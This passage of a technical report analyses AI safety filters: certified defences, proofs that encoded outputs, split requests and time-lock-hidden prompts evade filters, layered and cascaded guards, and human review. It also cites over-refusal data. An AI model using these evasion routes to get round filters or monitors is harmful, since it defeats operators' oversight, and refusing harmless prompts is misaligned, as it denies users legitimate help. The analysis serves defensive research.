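| 0 | Write an email to steal bank passwords lamp twelve over | 0.9 |
| 1 | Write an email to steal bank passwords lamp twelve | 1.2 |
| 2 | Write an email to steal bank passwords lamp | 1.7 |
| 3 | Write an email to steal bank passwords | 2.6 |
| 4 | Write an email to steal bank | 1.4 |

The full prompt scores only 0.9, so an ordinary filter would pass it. Erase-and-check blocks it because removing three words restores the original request, which scores 2.6.

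If the attacker adds at most *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. This proves that erase-and-check blocks the prompt whenever the underlying filter would have blocked that request, whichever tokens the attacker added. Erase-and-check is still a filter with one threshold. Its score for a prompt is the highest score the underlying filter gives any version, so adding up to *d* tokens can't bring it below the score of the original request.

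The filter's detection rate under such attacks is therefore at least as high as its rate on the same requests with nothing added, which an evaluator can measure without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured this rate on requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, detected 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, detected all 120 requests in its test set. These rates hold for any value of *d*.

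These results are still estimates, and they apply only to requests like those in AdvBench, which are short and blunt. If a filter blocks all 120 of 120 such requests, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate on them is below about 2.5%.

### The cost of checking every version

An attacker might also put the extra tokens in the middle of the request or scatter them through it. The same proof works if the method erases every block, or every combination of tokens, that the attacker could have added. The last column of the table gives the number of texts to score for a 100-token prompt when the attacker can add up to 20 tokens.

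| Where the attacker may add tokens | How the number of texts grows | Texts to score |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | In proportion to *d* | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Roughly as prompt length × *d* | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | Exponentially in *d* | About 7 × 10^20 |

With DistilBERT on a single fast chip, protecting a prompt against one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds, while protecting it against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) criticises the method for requiring exponential computation and notes that an attacker could add more tokens than the certificate covers. The length limit applies to every version of the method, but the computation is exponential only for scattered tokens.

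Each extra text the filter scores is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. Shortening a prompt can make it look more harmful, as when "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill". Suppose the invented filter from the earlier sections, with its threshold at 2.326, scores 21 versions of every prompt. If the 21 scores were independent, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to 19%. Raising the threshold to about 3.30 would bring that rate back to 1% but reduce the certified detection rate from 37% to about 10%.

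Scores of overlapping texts are far from independent, so the real loss is smaller. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, Kumar and colleagues measured a false positive rate of about 3% for Llama 2 and 2% for DistilBERT, which they had trained to treat shortened harmless prompts as harmless. But ChatGPT wrote their harmless prompts, such as a request to explain supply and demand. Real users' borderline requests would probably cause more false positives.

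Kumar and colleagues also tried quicker versions that check only some of the shortened texts. One checked a random 30% of them and still detected over 90% of attack prompts. That version has no certificate, because the random sample may leave out the original request. The test also used attacks designed against the plain classifier, so an attacker who adapted to the quicker version might succeed more often.

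### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is another way to get a certificate, and comes from image recognition. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the verdict that most of the copies receive. If the majority is large, a small change to the input can't overturn it, because the noisy copies of the changed input look much like the noisy copies of the original.

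According to *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used the Neyman–Pearson lemma in 2019 to turn this idea into an exact distance. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies of an image are judged "harmful", and the noise in each pixel has standard deviation *σ*. The lemma identifies the classifier whose share of "harmful" verdicts would fall fastest from 90% as the image changes. For that classifier, a change of size *r* reduces the share to Φ(1.28 − *r*/*σ*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The share reaches 50% when *r* is 1.28 × *σ*, so no smaller change can overturn the majority, whatever the classifier.

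With a *σ* of 0.5, the certified distance is 0.64. If 99% of the copies agreed, it would be 1.16. In practice the method estimates the share of copies that agree from a sample, so it has to use a lower confidence limit, as *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) explains. The certificate then has a small chance of being wrong.

Methods for text need a different kind of noise because you can't add a number to a word. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with similar ones, and its certificates cover changes to a small number of words. *Provable Defense Framework* measures the certified distance in token edits.

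SmoothLLM, a defence for chatbots, copies a prompt several times, randomly changes characters in each copy, runs the main model on all the copies and follows the majority of the responses. Its original certificate assumes that an attack fails once at least *k* characters of the string the attacker added have changed. An operator can't check this for attacks that don't exist yet. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing a small probability that an attack survives such changes. Its certificate still requires that the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt to them.

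Majority voting also gives weaker protection than erase-and-check. Kumar and colleagues prove that a filter that erases up to 20 tokens and follows the majority of its verdicts can't certify against more than 10 added tokens. Erase-and-check certifies against up to 20 because it blocks a prompt after a single harmful verdict. This one-sided rule works because harmless users have no reason to disguise their prompts as harmful, but it makes false positives more likely.

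### Certified changes and ordinary rewording

Certificates cover smaller or narrower changes than people make when they rephrase a request. For example, "Write an email that tricks people into giving me their bank passwords" can be rephrased as "Draft a message persuading customers to reveal their online banking login details", which shares only the word "their" with the original. A certificate against added tokens doesn't cover this change, because the original request is no longer in the text, and neither does a certificate against a few replaced words.

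*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a toxicity classifier against changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Every number may move by up to a limit *δ*. A toxic text has a certificate if its log-odds of being toxic stay above zero for every such change, and a harmless text has one if they stay below zero. But an attacker can't adjust the numbers directly. Swapping one word for another changes many of them at once, possibly by more than *δ*, so the certificate doesn't establish how many words can be replaced without changing the classifier's verdict.

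Pinneri and Louizos define a property closer to what an operator would want, which is that a reply and all its paraphrases get the same verdict. Proving that a filter has this property would require an exact definition of which texts mean the same thing, and people disagree about that even for single sentences.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check, SmoothLLM and four other defences on jailbreak prompts from public sources. The prompts were fluent requests, some framed as role-play, with no separate string of tokens to remove. Erasing more tokens did not change how often the attacks succeeded. This is consistent with the theorem behind erase-and-check, which applies only when erasing tokens recovers the harmful request.

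### Certifying a region inside the model

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to avoid having to define which texts count as similar. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through a guard and recorded the activations in its last layer. They then drew a box around these activations and checked whether every point in the box scored above the threshold.

The check is easy because the last step of the guard is a weighted sum. The score is lowest at the point in the box where each activation is at whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller. Suppose two activations have weights of 2 and −1. One harmful text has activations of 1 and 0, and another has 3 and 4, so both have log-odds of 2 and a score of 0.88. The lowest-scoring point in the box around them has activations of 1 and 4, which give log-odds of −2 and a score of 0.12.

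Kezins and colleagues tested guards they built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Every arrangement of boxes contained points below the threshold, even when they rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly. They call these points safety holes, but the name may be too strong because a low-scoring corner may be far from any harmful text, as in the example, and they can't recover a prompt that would produce it.

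Even if a box had no holes, a certificate for it could leave out most harmful texts. For the Llama guard, a single box contained only 23% of those held out for testing. Kezins and colleagues also modelled the harmful activations with bell curves to calculate a probability. At the threshold that best balanced the two error rates, they report certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures are averages over the fitted curves, not worst cases.

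### Detecting manipulation instead of harm

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting a manipulated input is closely linked to working out what the original was. If a detector labels ordinary inputs correctly and, for every change up to a distance *ε*, either gives the right label or rejects the input, one can use it to build a classifier that never rejects and gives the right label for every change up to *ε*/2.

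The classifier runs the detector on the changed input and uses its label if the detector accepts the input. Otherwise, it searches everything within *ε*/2 of the changed input for an input that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that input. The search always succeeds because the original input lies within *ε*/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most *ε* from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance.

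Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors for manipulated images. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For example, one detector's claim implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. The developers had tested most of the detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them with stronger ones.

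The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. The search it relies on could take impractically long, so a good detector might exist even if nobody can build an equally good classifier that runs in reasonable time. Tramèr argues that this possibility is unlikely to help much, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. The proof also needs a measure of distance in which going from one input to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The number of token edits is such a measure, but there is no agreed one for differences in meaning.

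The result applies more narrowly to a guardian filter, which can block anything that looks manipulated without recovering the original label. This also blocks harmless text that looks odd, so the manipulation detector is itself another filter with false positives and misses. If developers tested such a detector only on known attacks, Tramèr's results are a reason to distrust a claim that it catches nearly everything.

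### Filtering by meaning

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. Their first argument is about computer programs. A program that runs a long calculation and then deletes the user's files is harmful only if the calculation finishes, and no procedure can correctly determine whether it will for every such program. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none have. Recognising every harmful program while passing every harmless one is therefore an undecidable problem.

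The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't technically apply to real systems, where both are limited, but they point out that virus detection is hard in practice too. Undecidability also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about nearly all the programs people submit. A filter could even miss nothing by blocking every program it can't verify, but it would then block many harmless programs too.

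The second argument does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose a user can tell the model to write its answer in any private code, and the filter receives only the answer. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second. A permitted answer could therefore be an encoded forbidden one, so a filter that counts encoded forbidden text as forbidden has to block everything or nothing.

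This requires a model that can apply any code without mistakes and a filter without access to the code. It also requires counting every possible code as a threat. A code that turns a weapons recipe into a fluent article about gardening exists mathematically, but a user who doesn't know the recipe would have trouble specifying one. More practical codes tend to produce strange-looking text, which a filter can block, though it would also block some harmless computer code and data. The exchange classifiers described earlier also take the prompt as input, and the prompt may contain the instruction to use a code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their result about outputs doesn't cover such filters.

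### Harm spread over several outputs

A user can also ask for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Their examples include malicious software made of functions that ordinary programs also use. Each function is harmless by itself, so even a filter that judged every output correctly would pass them all.

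Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three such parts each score 0.5 on the invented filter. To block them, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.5, which would also block 31% of all harmless items, including the same functions when other people ask for them. The two kinds of user differ in what they do with the parts, and the text of one output may contain no evidence of that.

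Even a filter that permits only two different outputs could let any text through, because the model could use them to spell out its answer one binary digit per request. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 requests. The scheme would work only if the model followed it without errors and no input filter recognised the requests.

The argument is strongest when the parts are hard to produce and easy to combine. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know how the parts fit together. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet reveals nothing, because anyone who can put them in the right order already knows the text. They conclude that the risk has to be judged case by case, and they recommend computer security measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A filter that scores whole conversations can catch some mosaics, but not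 those that a user spreads over several conversations or accounts.

### Prompts that no faster filter can recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

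One such puzzle is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. If *n* is 77, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. The powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 2^10, or 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and billions of squarings, cryptographers assume that nobody without the primes can find the answer much faster than by doing the squarings one by one.

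In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The encrypted request and the puzzle together look like random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random digits to choose between possible next words, so the attacker supplies these digits. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't detect the hidden request.

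If such a filter blocks 1% of innocent prompts, it also blocks about 1% of these harmful ones. Its ROC curve for these harmful prompts is the diagonal, so the operator can block more of them only by blocking an equally large share of innocent prompts.

Ball and colleagues proved that such models exist, not that ordinary models behave this way. They built the model in the proof to look for hidden puzzles, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, that took over $60 million. This is a good reason for caution about a model from an untrusted supplier, who could have trained it to respond to hidden messages. It is a weaker reason for caution when the model's developer also runs the filter and has no wish to get past it.

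The theorem also requires a large variety of innocent prompts, because a short list would leave no room for a hidden message. The theorem would therefore not apply if an operator accepted only prompts from an approved list. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a similar restriction and note that it would turn the model into a large lookup table.

A filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues question why anyone would then use the untrusted model instead of the filter. They note that Bengio and colleagues, who proposed the cautious guardrail described earlier, later accepted that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. But a system that is good at judging answers may be worse at writing them, so an operator could have reason to use both. Two further theorems cover filters with more computing time than the model, but only if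 the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one.

Even when a hidden request gets past the prompt filter, an output filter can still block a plainly harmful answer. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It assumes that the harm is hidden so well in the answer that nobody can recognise it in a reasonable time, as in their example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They accept that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Someone who wants written instructions for a weapon has to be able to read them, so a capable filter usually can too, unless the user has asked for them to be encoded.

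These theorems apply only to filters that work from outside the model. The probes at Anthropic and Google read the model's activations, so they might detect a hidden request once the model has decrypted it. No theorem guarantees this, because a supplier who trained a model to hide requests could also train it to disguise its activations.

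## What do extra thresholds, extra filters and human review add?

Operators often try to make up for a filter's mistakes by adding a second filter and blocking an item if either one flags it. Suppose the invented filter, which detects 37% of harmful items at a false positive rate of 1%, is paired with another that has the same error rates. If the two filters err independently, the probability that a harmful item passes both is 0.628 × 0.628, or 39%, so detection rises to 61%. The false positive rate rises to about 2%. Lowering the threshold of a single filter to about 2.05 would also give a false positive rate of 2%, but that filter would detect only 48% of harmful items.

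If the two filters make identical mistakes, adding the second changes nothing. If they miss the same harmful items but block different harmless ones, adding the second makes the result worse, because detection stays at 37% while the false positive rate doubles.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that judge the same inputs. If the filters have miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

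joint miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

For the invented pair, a correlation of 0.55 gives a joint miss rate of about 52%. At that rate, the pair does no better than one filter with a lower threshold if the false positives don't overlap.

Blocking when either filter would block also discards information. An item that scores 2.2 on both filters is allowed, because each threshold is 2.326. Yet if the scores are independent, they multiply the odds of harm by about 120, while a single score at the threshold multiplies them by only 14. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best rule for this pair puts one threshold on the sum of the scores. This rule detects 78% of harmful items at a 2% false positive rate. Anthropic's final system uses the same idea, adding weighted log-odds from two classifiers.

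### How far real errors overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions a filter should block. The five filters were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models instructed to act as judges.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
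|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang also calculates how many independent filters would have the same joint miss rate as the actual filters, by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the filters' geometric mean miss rate. The two judges had a joint miss rate of 0.052 and a geometric mean miss rate of 0.105, and ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is 1.3, so the second judge added about as much as a third of an independent filter.

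A filter's miss rate was a poor guide to how many harmful actions it caught that the judges missed. A package of extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions, yet it caught two or three that a group of three judges had missed.

The errors of rules and judges may overlap more on other data, because developers had tuned the rules on some of the data in this test. On a set of actions from another source, the rules missed 52.9%, and their errors were about halfway between independent of the judges' errors and fully overlapping with them. Some actions are hard for any filter to classify, and this difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the method, so the overlap doesn't prove that language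 models share a particular blind spot. Yang's test also had no adaptive attacker, who could look for actions that every filter misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals in a stack of seven safeguards around an older open model, using 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. When they tested the safeguards separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one setup. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been 81%, so the safeguards refused many of the same prompts. But the assembled system refused 83%. Some of the safeguards change how the model answers, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone. The system also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

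They also attacked four pairs of components from the stack, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. Most of the full stack's protection came from one guard model. If some components change what others receive, an operator therefore can't work out the stack's error rates from tests of each component, even knowing how their errors are correlated.

### A cheap first stage and a costly second one

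The simplest version of the cascade described earlier blocks an item only if both filters flag it. If their errors are independent, the detection rates multiply, and so do the false positive rates. The first stage can have a low threshold because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, a false positive there leads to another check rather than a refusal.

Suppose the invented filter is the first stage, with a threshold of 0.355. It flags 95% of harmful items and 36% of harmless ones. The second stage is the better version from earlier, whose harmful scores average 3 and which alone detects 75% of harmful items at a 1% false positive rate. In the cascade, it can use a lower threshold and still keep the overall false positive rate at 1%. If the two stages' errors are independent, the cascade detects 82% of harmful items, and the costly second stage processes only about a third of the traffic.

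The gain in detection disappears if the second stage repeats the first stage's judgements. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two differently worded prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency". This cascade also can't detect more than the 95% of harmful items that the first stage flags.

*GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports a variant that pairs a guard of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion and escalates items when the first stage is uncertain. The table gives the pair's F1 on PolyGuard, a safety benchmark with separate parts for prompts and replies.

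| Confidence cutoff | Prompts escalated | Replies escalated | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 43% | 35% | 77.4% | 65.0% |
| 0.99 | 62% | 58% | 81.1% | 70.2% |

The cascade's accuracy fell between that of the small guard and that of the large one, so it saved computation but didn't improve on the accuracy of running the large guard on everything. The first stage can still use much of the computation when a smaller share of traffic is escalated. In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used about 77% of the total computation because it had to process every exchange.

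### Two thresholds with a band in between

A single filter can also use two thresholds, blocking high scores, passing low ones and sending those in between for review. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a question the developer writes. They placed it around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and used 970 prompts. Of these, 520 were blunt harmful requests from AdvBench. The other 450 came from XSTest, a test of exaggerated refusals, and comprised 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

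The single gate blocked prompts that scored at least 0.5. The tiered gate blocked prompts that scored at least 0.9 and passed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the language model wrote a reply, and Jev blocked the reply if its harm score was at least 0.5. No person took part in this review. The table also includes versions with other thresholds.

| Gate | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Prompts sent to review |
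|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 1.2% | None |
| Single, 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | None |
| Tiered, 0.3 and 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Tiered, review switched off | 6.5% | 1.6% | None |
| Single, 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | None |
| Tiered, 0.6 and 0.8 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The tiered gate refused 4.0% of harmless prompts instead of 10.8% because of its higher threshold. With the review switched off, it is a single gate with a threshold of 0.9, and it refused only 1.6%. Switching the review on stopped seven more replies to harmful prompts and six more to harmless ones. Lowering the single gate's threshold from 0.9 to 0.765 also stopped six more replies to harmless prompts, but it stopped about twice as many additional replies to harmful prompts as the review did.

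The tiered gate did better than the single gate only after Cognetti and Krishnamachari adjusted all three of its thresholds, including the one for replies. It then answered 3.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 4.6% for the single gate at the same refusal rate, a difference of about five prompts in 720. They chose the thresholds using the same prompts as the comparison, which favours the gate with more settings to adjust.

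For a fairer test, they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of harmless prompts to be refused, and tested them on the rest. The best tiered gate on the first set used no review. On the remaining prompts, both gates answered 2.8% of the harmful ones and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones. The 14.0% is 14 of 100 harmless prompts, and a true rate of 10% would produce at least that many refusals about one time in eight.

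The scoring may understate the value of the review. Every reply that wasn't a refusal counted as an answer, whether or not it was harmful, so a reviewer that correctly passes a safe reply to a harmful prompt gets a worse result. One author read 40 replies to harmful prompts that weren't refusals, all from the model without a filter, and found that six were safe. On the other hand, a co-author read the 13 replies that the review had blocked and found that six of those were safe too.

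The review might have worked better if Jev had scored each reply together with its prompt, as exchange classifiers do. Reading the reply helped with "What is suicide?", which scored 0.59 as a prompt and 0.03 as a reply. It did not help with a question about choking an opponent in judo, which scored 0.88 as a prompt and 0.80 as a reply. A middle band can help when new evidence resolves the uncertainty, but it does nothing about harmful prompts that score below the band.

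### Deferral by confidence

Some systems describe the middle band in terms of confidence: the guard acts on its verdict when its confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the item to a person or a stronger model. For a guard with two possible verdicts, a confidence threshold of 0.9 is the same as harm thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9. The operator has to predict how many items will fall between those two thresholds, and that number can change with the traffic.

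Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UNIGUARD* on a guard with 0.6 billion parameters. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as prompts, conversations and AI agent logs, and trained the guard on them. During training, they compared the guard's confidence in one version of a case with the probability it gave to the right verdict on the others, and penalised overconfidence more than excess caution.

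They then chose a confidence threshold on similar data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of items itself. The table shows the share of items the guard decided, and its F1 on those items, for three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies.

| Benchmark | Share decided, no calibration training | F1 | Share decided, with calibration training | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 87.5% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
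| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 79.9% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 85.4% | 75.9% | 82.3% |

Without the calibration training, an operator with a million items who planned for 200,000 deferrals would have received about 580,000 to 660,000. The training made the workload much easier to predict, but it didn't necessarily make the guard better at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. F1 was higher without the training, but it was measured on a smaller and probably easier set of items. A fair comparison would have both versions of the guard defer the same number of items.

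Some guards give the operator only a verdict, with no confidence score. For these, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) uses a separate model that receives the item and the guard's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right. The paper covers three guards and 13 public datasets, and always tests the estimator on a dataset it has not seen. The table gives the best results with GPT-5.4 as the estimator.

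| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Estimator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% |

A guard has only two possible verdicts, so judging one wrong means giving the other. The estimator is therefore a second filter, and much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better classifier than the guards. Faulkner and colleagues compared the estimator with accepting every verdict, which doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better classification and how much from any special skill at recognising errors.

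They also used smaller estimators that give the probability that a verdict is right, so an operator can keep the most reliable verdicts and defer the others. With the best estimators, an operator who wanted at most 10% of the kept verdicts to be wrong could keep only 24% to 36% of all verdicts, depending on the guard. The probabilities ranked verdicts fairly well but were poorly calibrated on new datasets, with an average error of at least 20 percentage points. An operator would therefore need labelled items from current traffic to know which cutoff gives a 10% error rate. Most of the datasets consist of attacks or harmful requests, so the share of verdicts an operator could keep would differ in ordinary traffic.

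### What reviewers can handle

Human reviewers can use context that a scoring model lacks, but they are slow. Suppose people review every exchange that scores between 1.00 and 2.326 on the invented filter. If they never made a mistake, detection would rise from 37% to 84% with no additional false positives. In a million exchanges, about 47 harmful ones and 149,000 harmless ones would fall in that range. At a minute each, reading them would take nearly 2,500 hours.

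A team that can review 1,000 items, which takes about 17 hours, can cover only those that score between about 2.29 and 2.326. It would find one or two of the 63 harmful items that the filter misses. If the team reviewed 1,000 blocked items instead, it could release about 996 harmless ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, as the earlier calculation assumed, the two reviews are worth roughly the same.

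Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless items in the wide band, they would add almost 3,000 false blocks. In the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, one annotator judged 124 model responses twice, with a gap in between, and changed the verdict on 7% of them. Many of these responses were hard to judge, but so are the items that a filter sends for review.

Sending a harmful action for review should count as catching it only if a reviewer is available, stops the action in time and reaches the correct verdict. One of Yang's judges answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Counting those answers as catches instead of misses reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in that judge's favour.

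Some operators can't use human review. Faulkner and colleagues note that major AI platforms offer customers settings in which nobody may read their data. A model may still be able to read the data, but stricter settings rule that out too. When the estimator received only scrambled fingerprints of the text, it could keep at most 14% of verdicts at a 10% error rate, and less than 2% for two of the three guards.

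### A guard that advises the model

A false positive harms the user less if the guard doesn't block anything. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardAdvisor, a guard trained to label a prompt and write a short explanation. If the guard labels the prompt as harmful or needing special care, the system adds the explanation to the prompt, and the main model produces the answer. A harmless question about reproductive health can then get a factual answer even if the guard flags it.

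GuardAdvisor correctly judged 95.1% of harmless prompts and 86.0% of harmful ones, counting a verdict as correct only if its explanation agreed with it. An earlier version with less varied training correctly judged 69.0% of harmless prompts and 97.8% of harmful ones, so the improvement on harmless prompts came with many more missed harmful prompts.

Huang and colleagues also had a language model compare GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without the advice. The judge preferred the advised answer in 63% of cases where the prompt contained errors such as typos, and in 69% of cases that tested honesty about the model's limits. All of these prompts were harmless, so the comparison doesn't show how often the main model follows a harmful request despite a warning.

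The advice increased the average response time by 2% to 10%, with the higher figure for traffic in which one prompt in ten was harmful. False positives do less harm under this arrangement, but the final decision is left to the model that the filter was meant to guard. A jailbreak that overrides the model's safety training may also override the advice. A proven bound on the filter's miss rate therefore limits how often the warning is missing, but not how often the system gives harmful help.

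### Thresholds for each category

As the earlier example of biology and cybersecurity showed, separate thresholds can do better than one shared threshold. The width of the review band may also need to differ between categories. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives an example with a threshold of 0.15. With a margin of 0.05 on either side, scores between 0.10 and 0.20 go to review. With a margin of 0.15, everything from 0 to 0.30 does, which could include most of the traffic.

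The false positives from different categories add up. If ten category filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless items, and their errors are independent, together they block about 9.6%. To keep the overall rate near 1% with the same rate for every filter, each could wrongly block only about 0.1%. With scores like those in the running example, detection in each category would fall from 37% to 14%. The operator could instead allow more false positives in the most serious category and fewer in the others, which would catch more harmful items in that category but fewer in the rest.

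No threshold helps with a kind of harm that the scoring model wasn't trained to recognise. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports tests in which Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Specialised guards raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but could miss more harmful content when it fell outside the categories their developers had documented.

### Monitoring whole accounts

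Account monitoring combines evidence from many exchanges, so it can detect a pattern that no single exchange reveals. Suppose an account sends ten requests and the operator averages their scores on the invented filter. If the scores are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. A threshold of 0.74 on this average flags 1% of accounts that send only harmless requests, and more than 99.9% of accounts that send only harmful ones.

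If only one of the ten requests is harmful, the same rule flags 4.5% of such accounts, because the harmless requests dilute the evidence. The filter for each exchange would block that one request 37% of the time. Monitoring accounts therefore works best as an addition to that filter.

Averaging an account's scores also helps against harm spread over several outputs, if the parts come from one account and score slightly above average. The rule detects 80% of accounts with 40 requests that average 0.5, at a false positive rate of 1% per account. But it would also flag 80% of toxicologists and security researchers whose harmless requests follow the same pattern. More requests make the average more precise without showing why it is high. The operator needs other evidence, such as a verified employer or what the user does with the answers.

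The monitor also needs time to collect evidence, so it may flag an account only after the user has received the harmful answer. If the user splits the requests across several accounts, the operator can link those accounts only by keeping records of users' behaviour, which may conflict with a promise not to retain their data.
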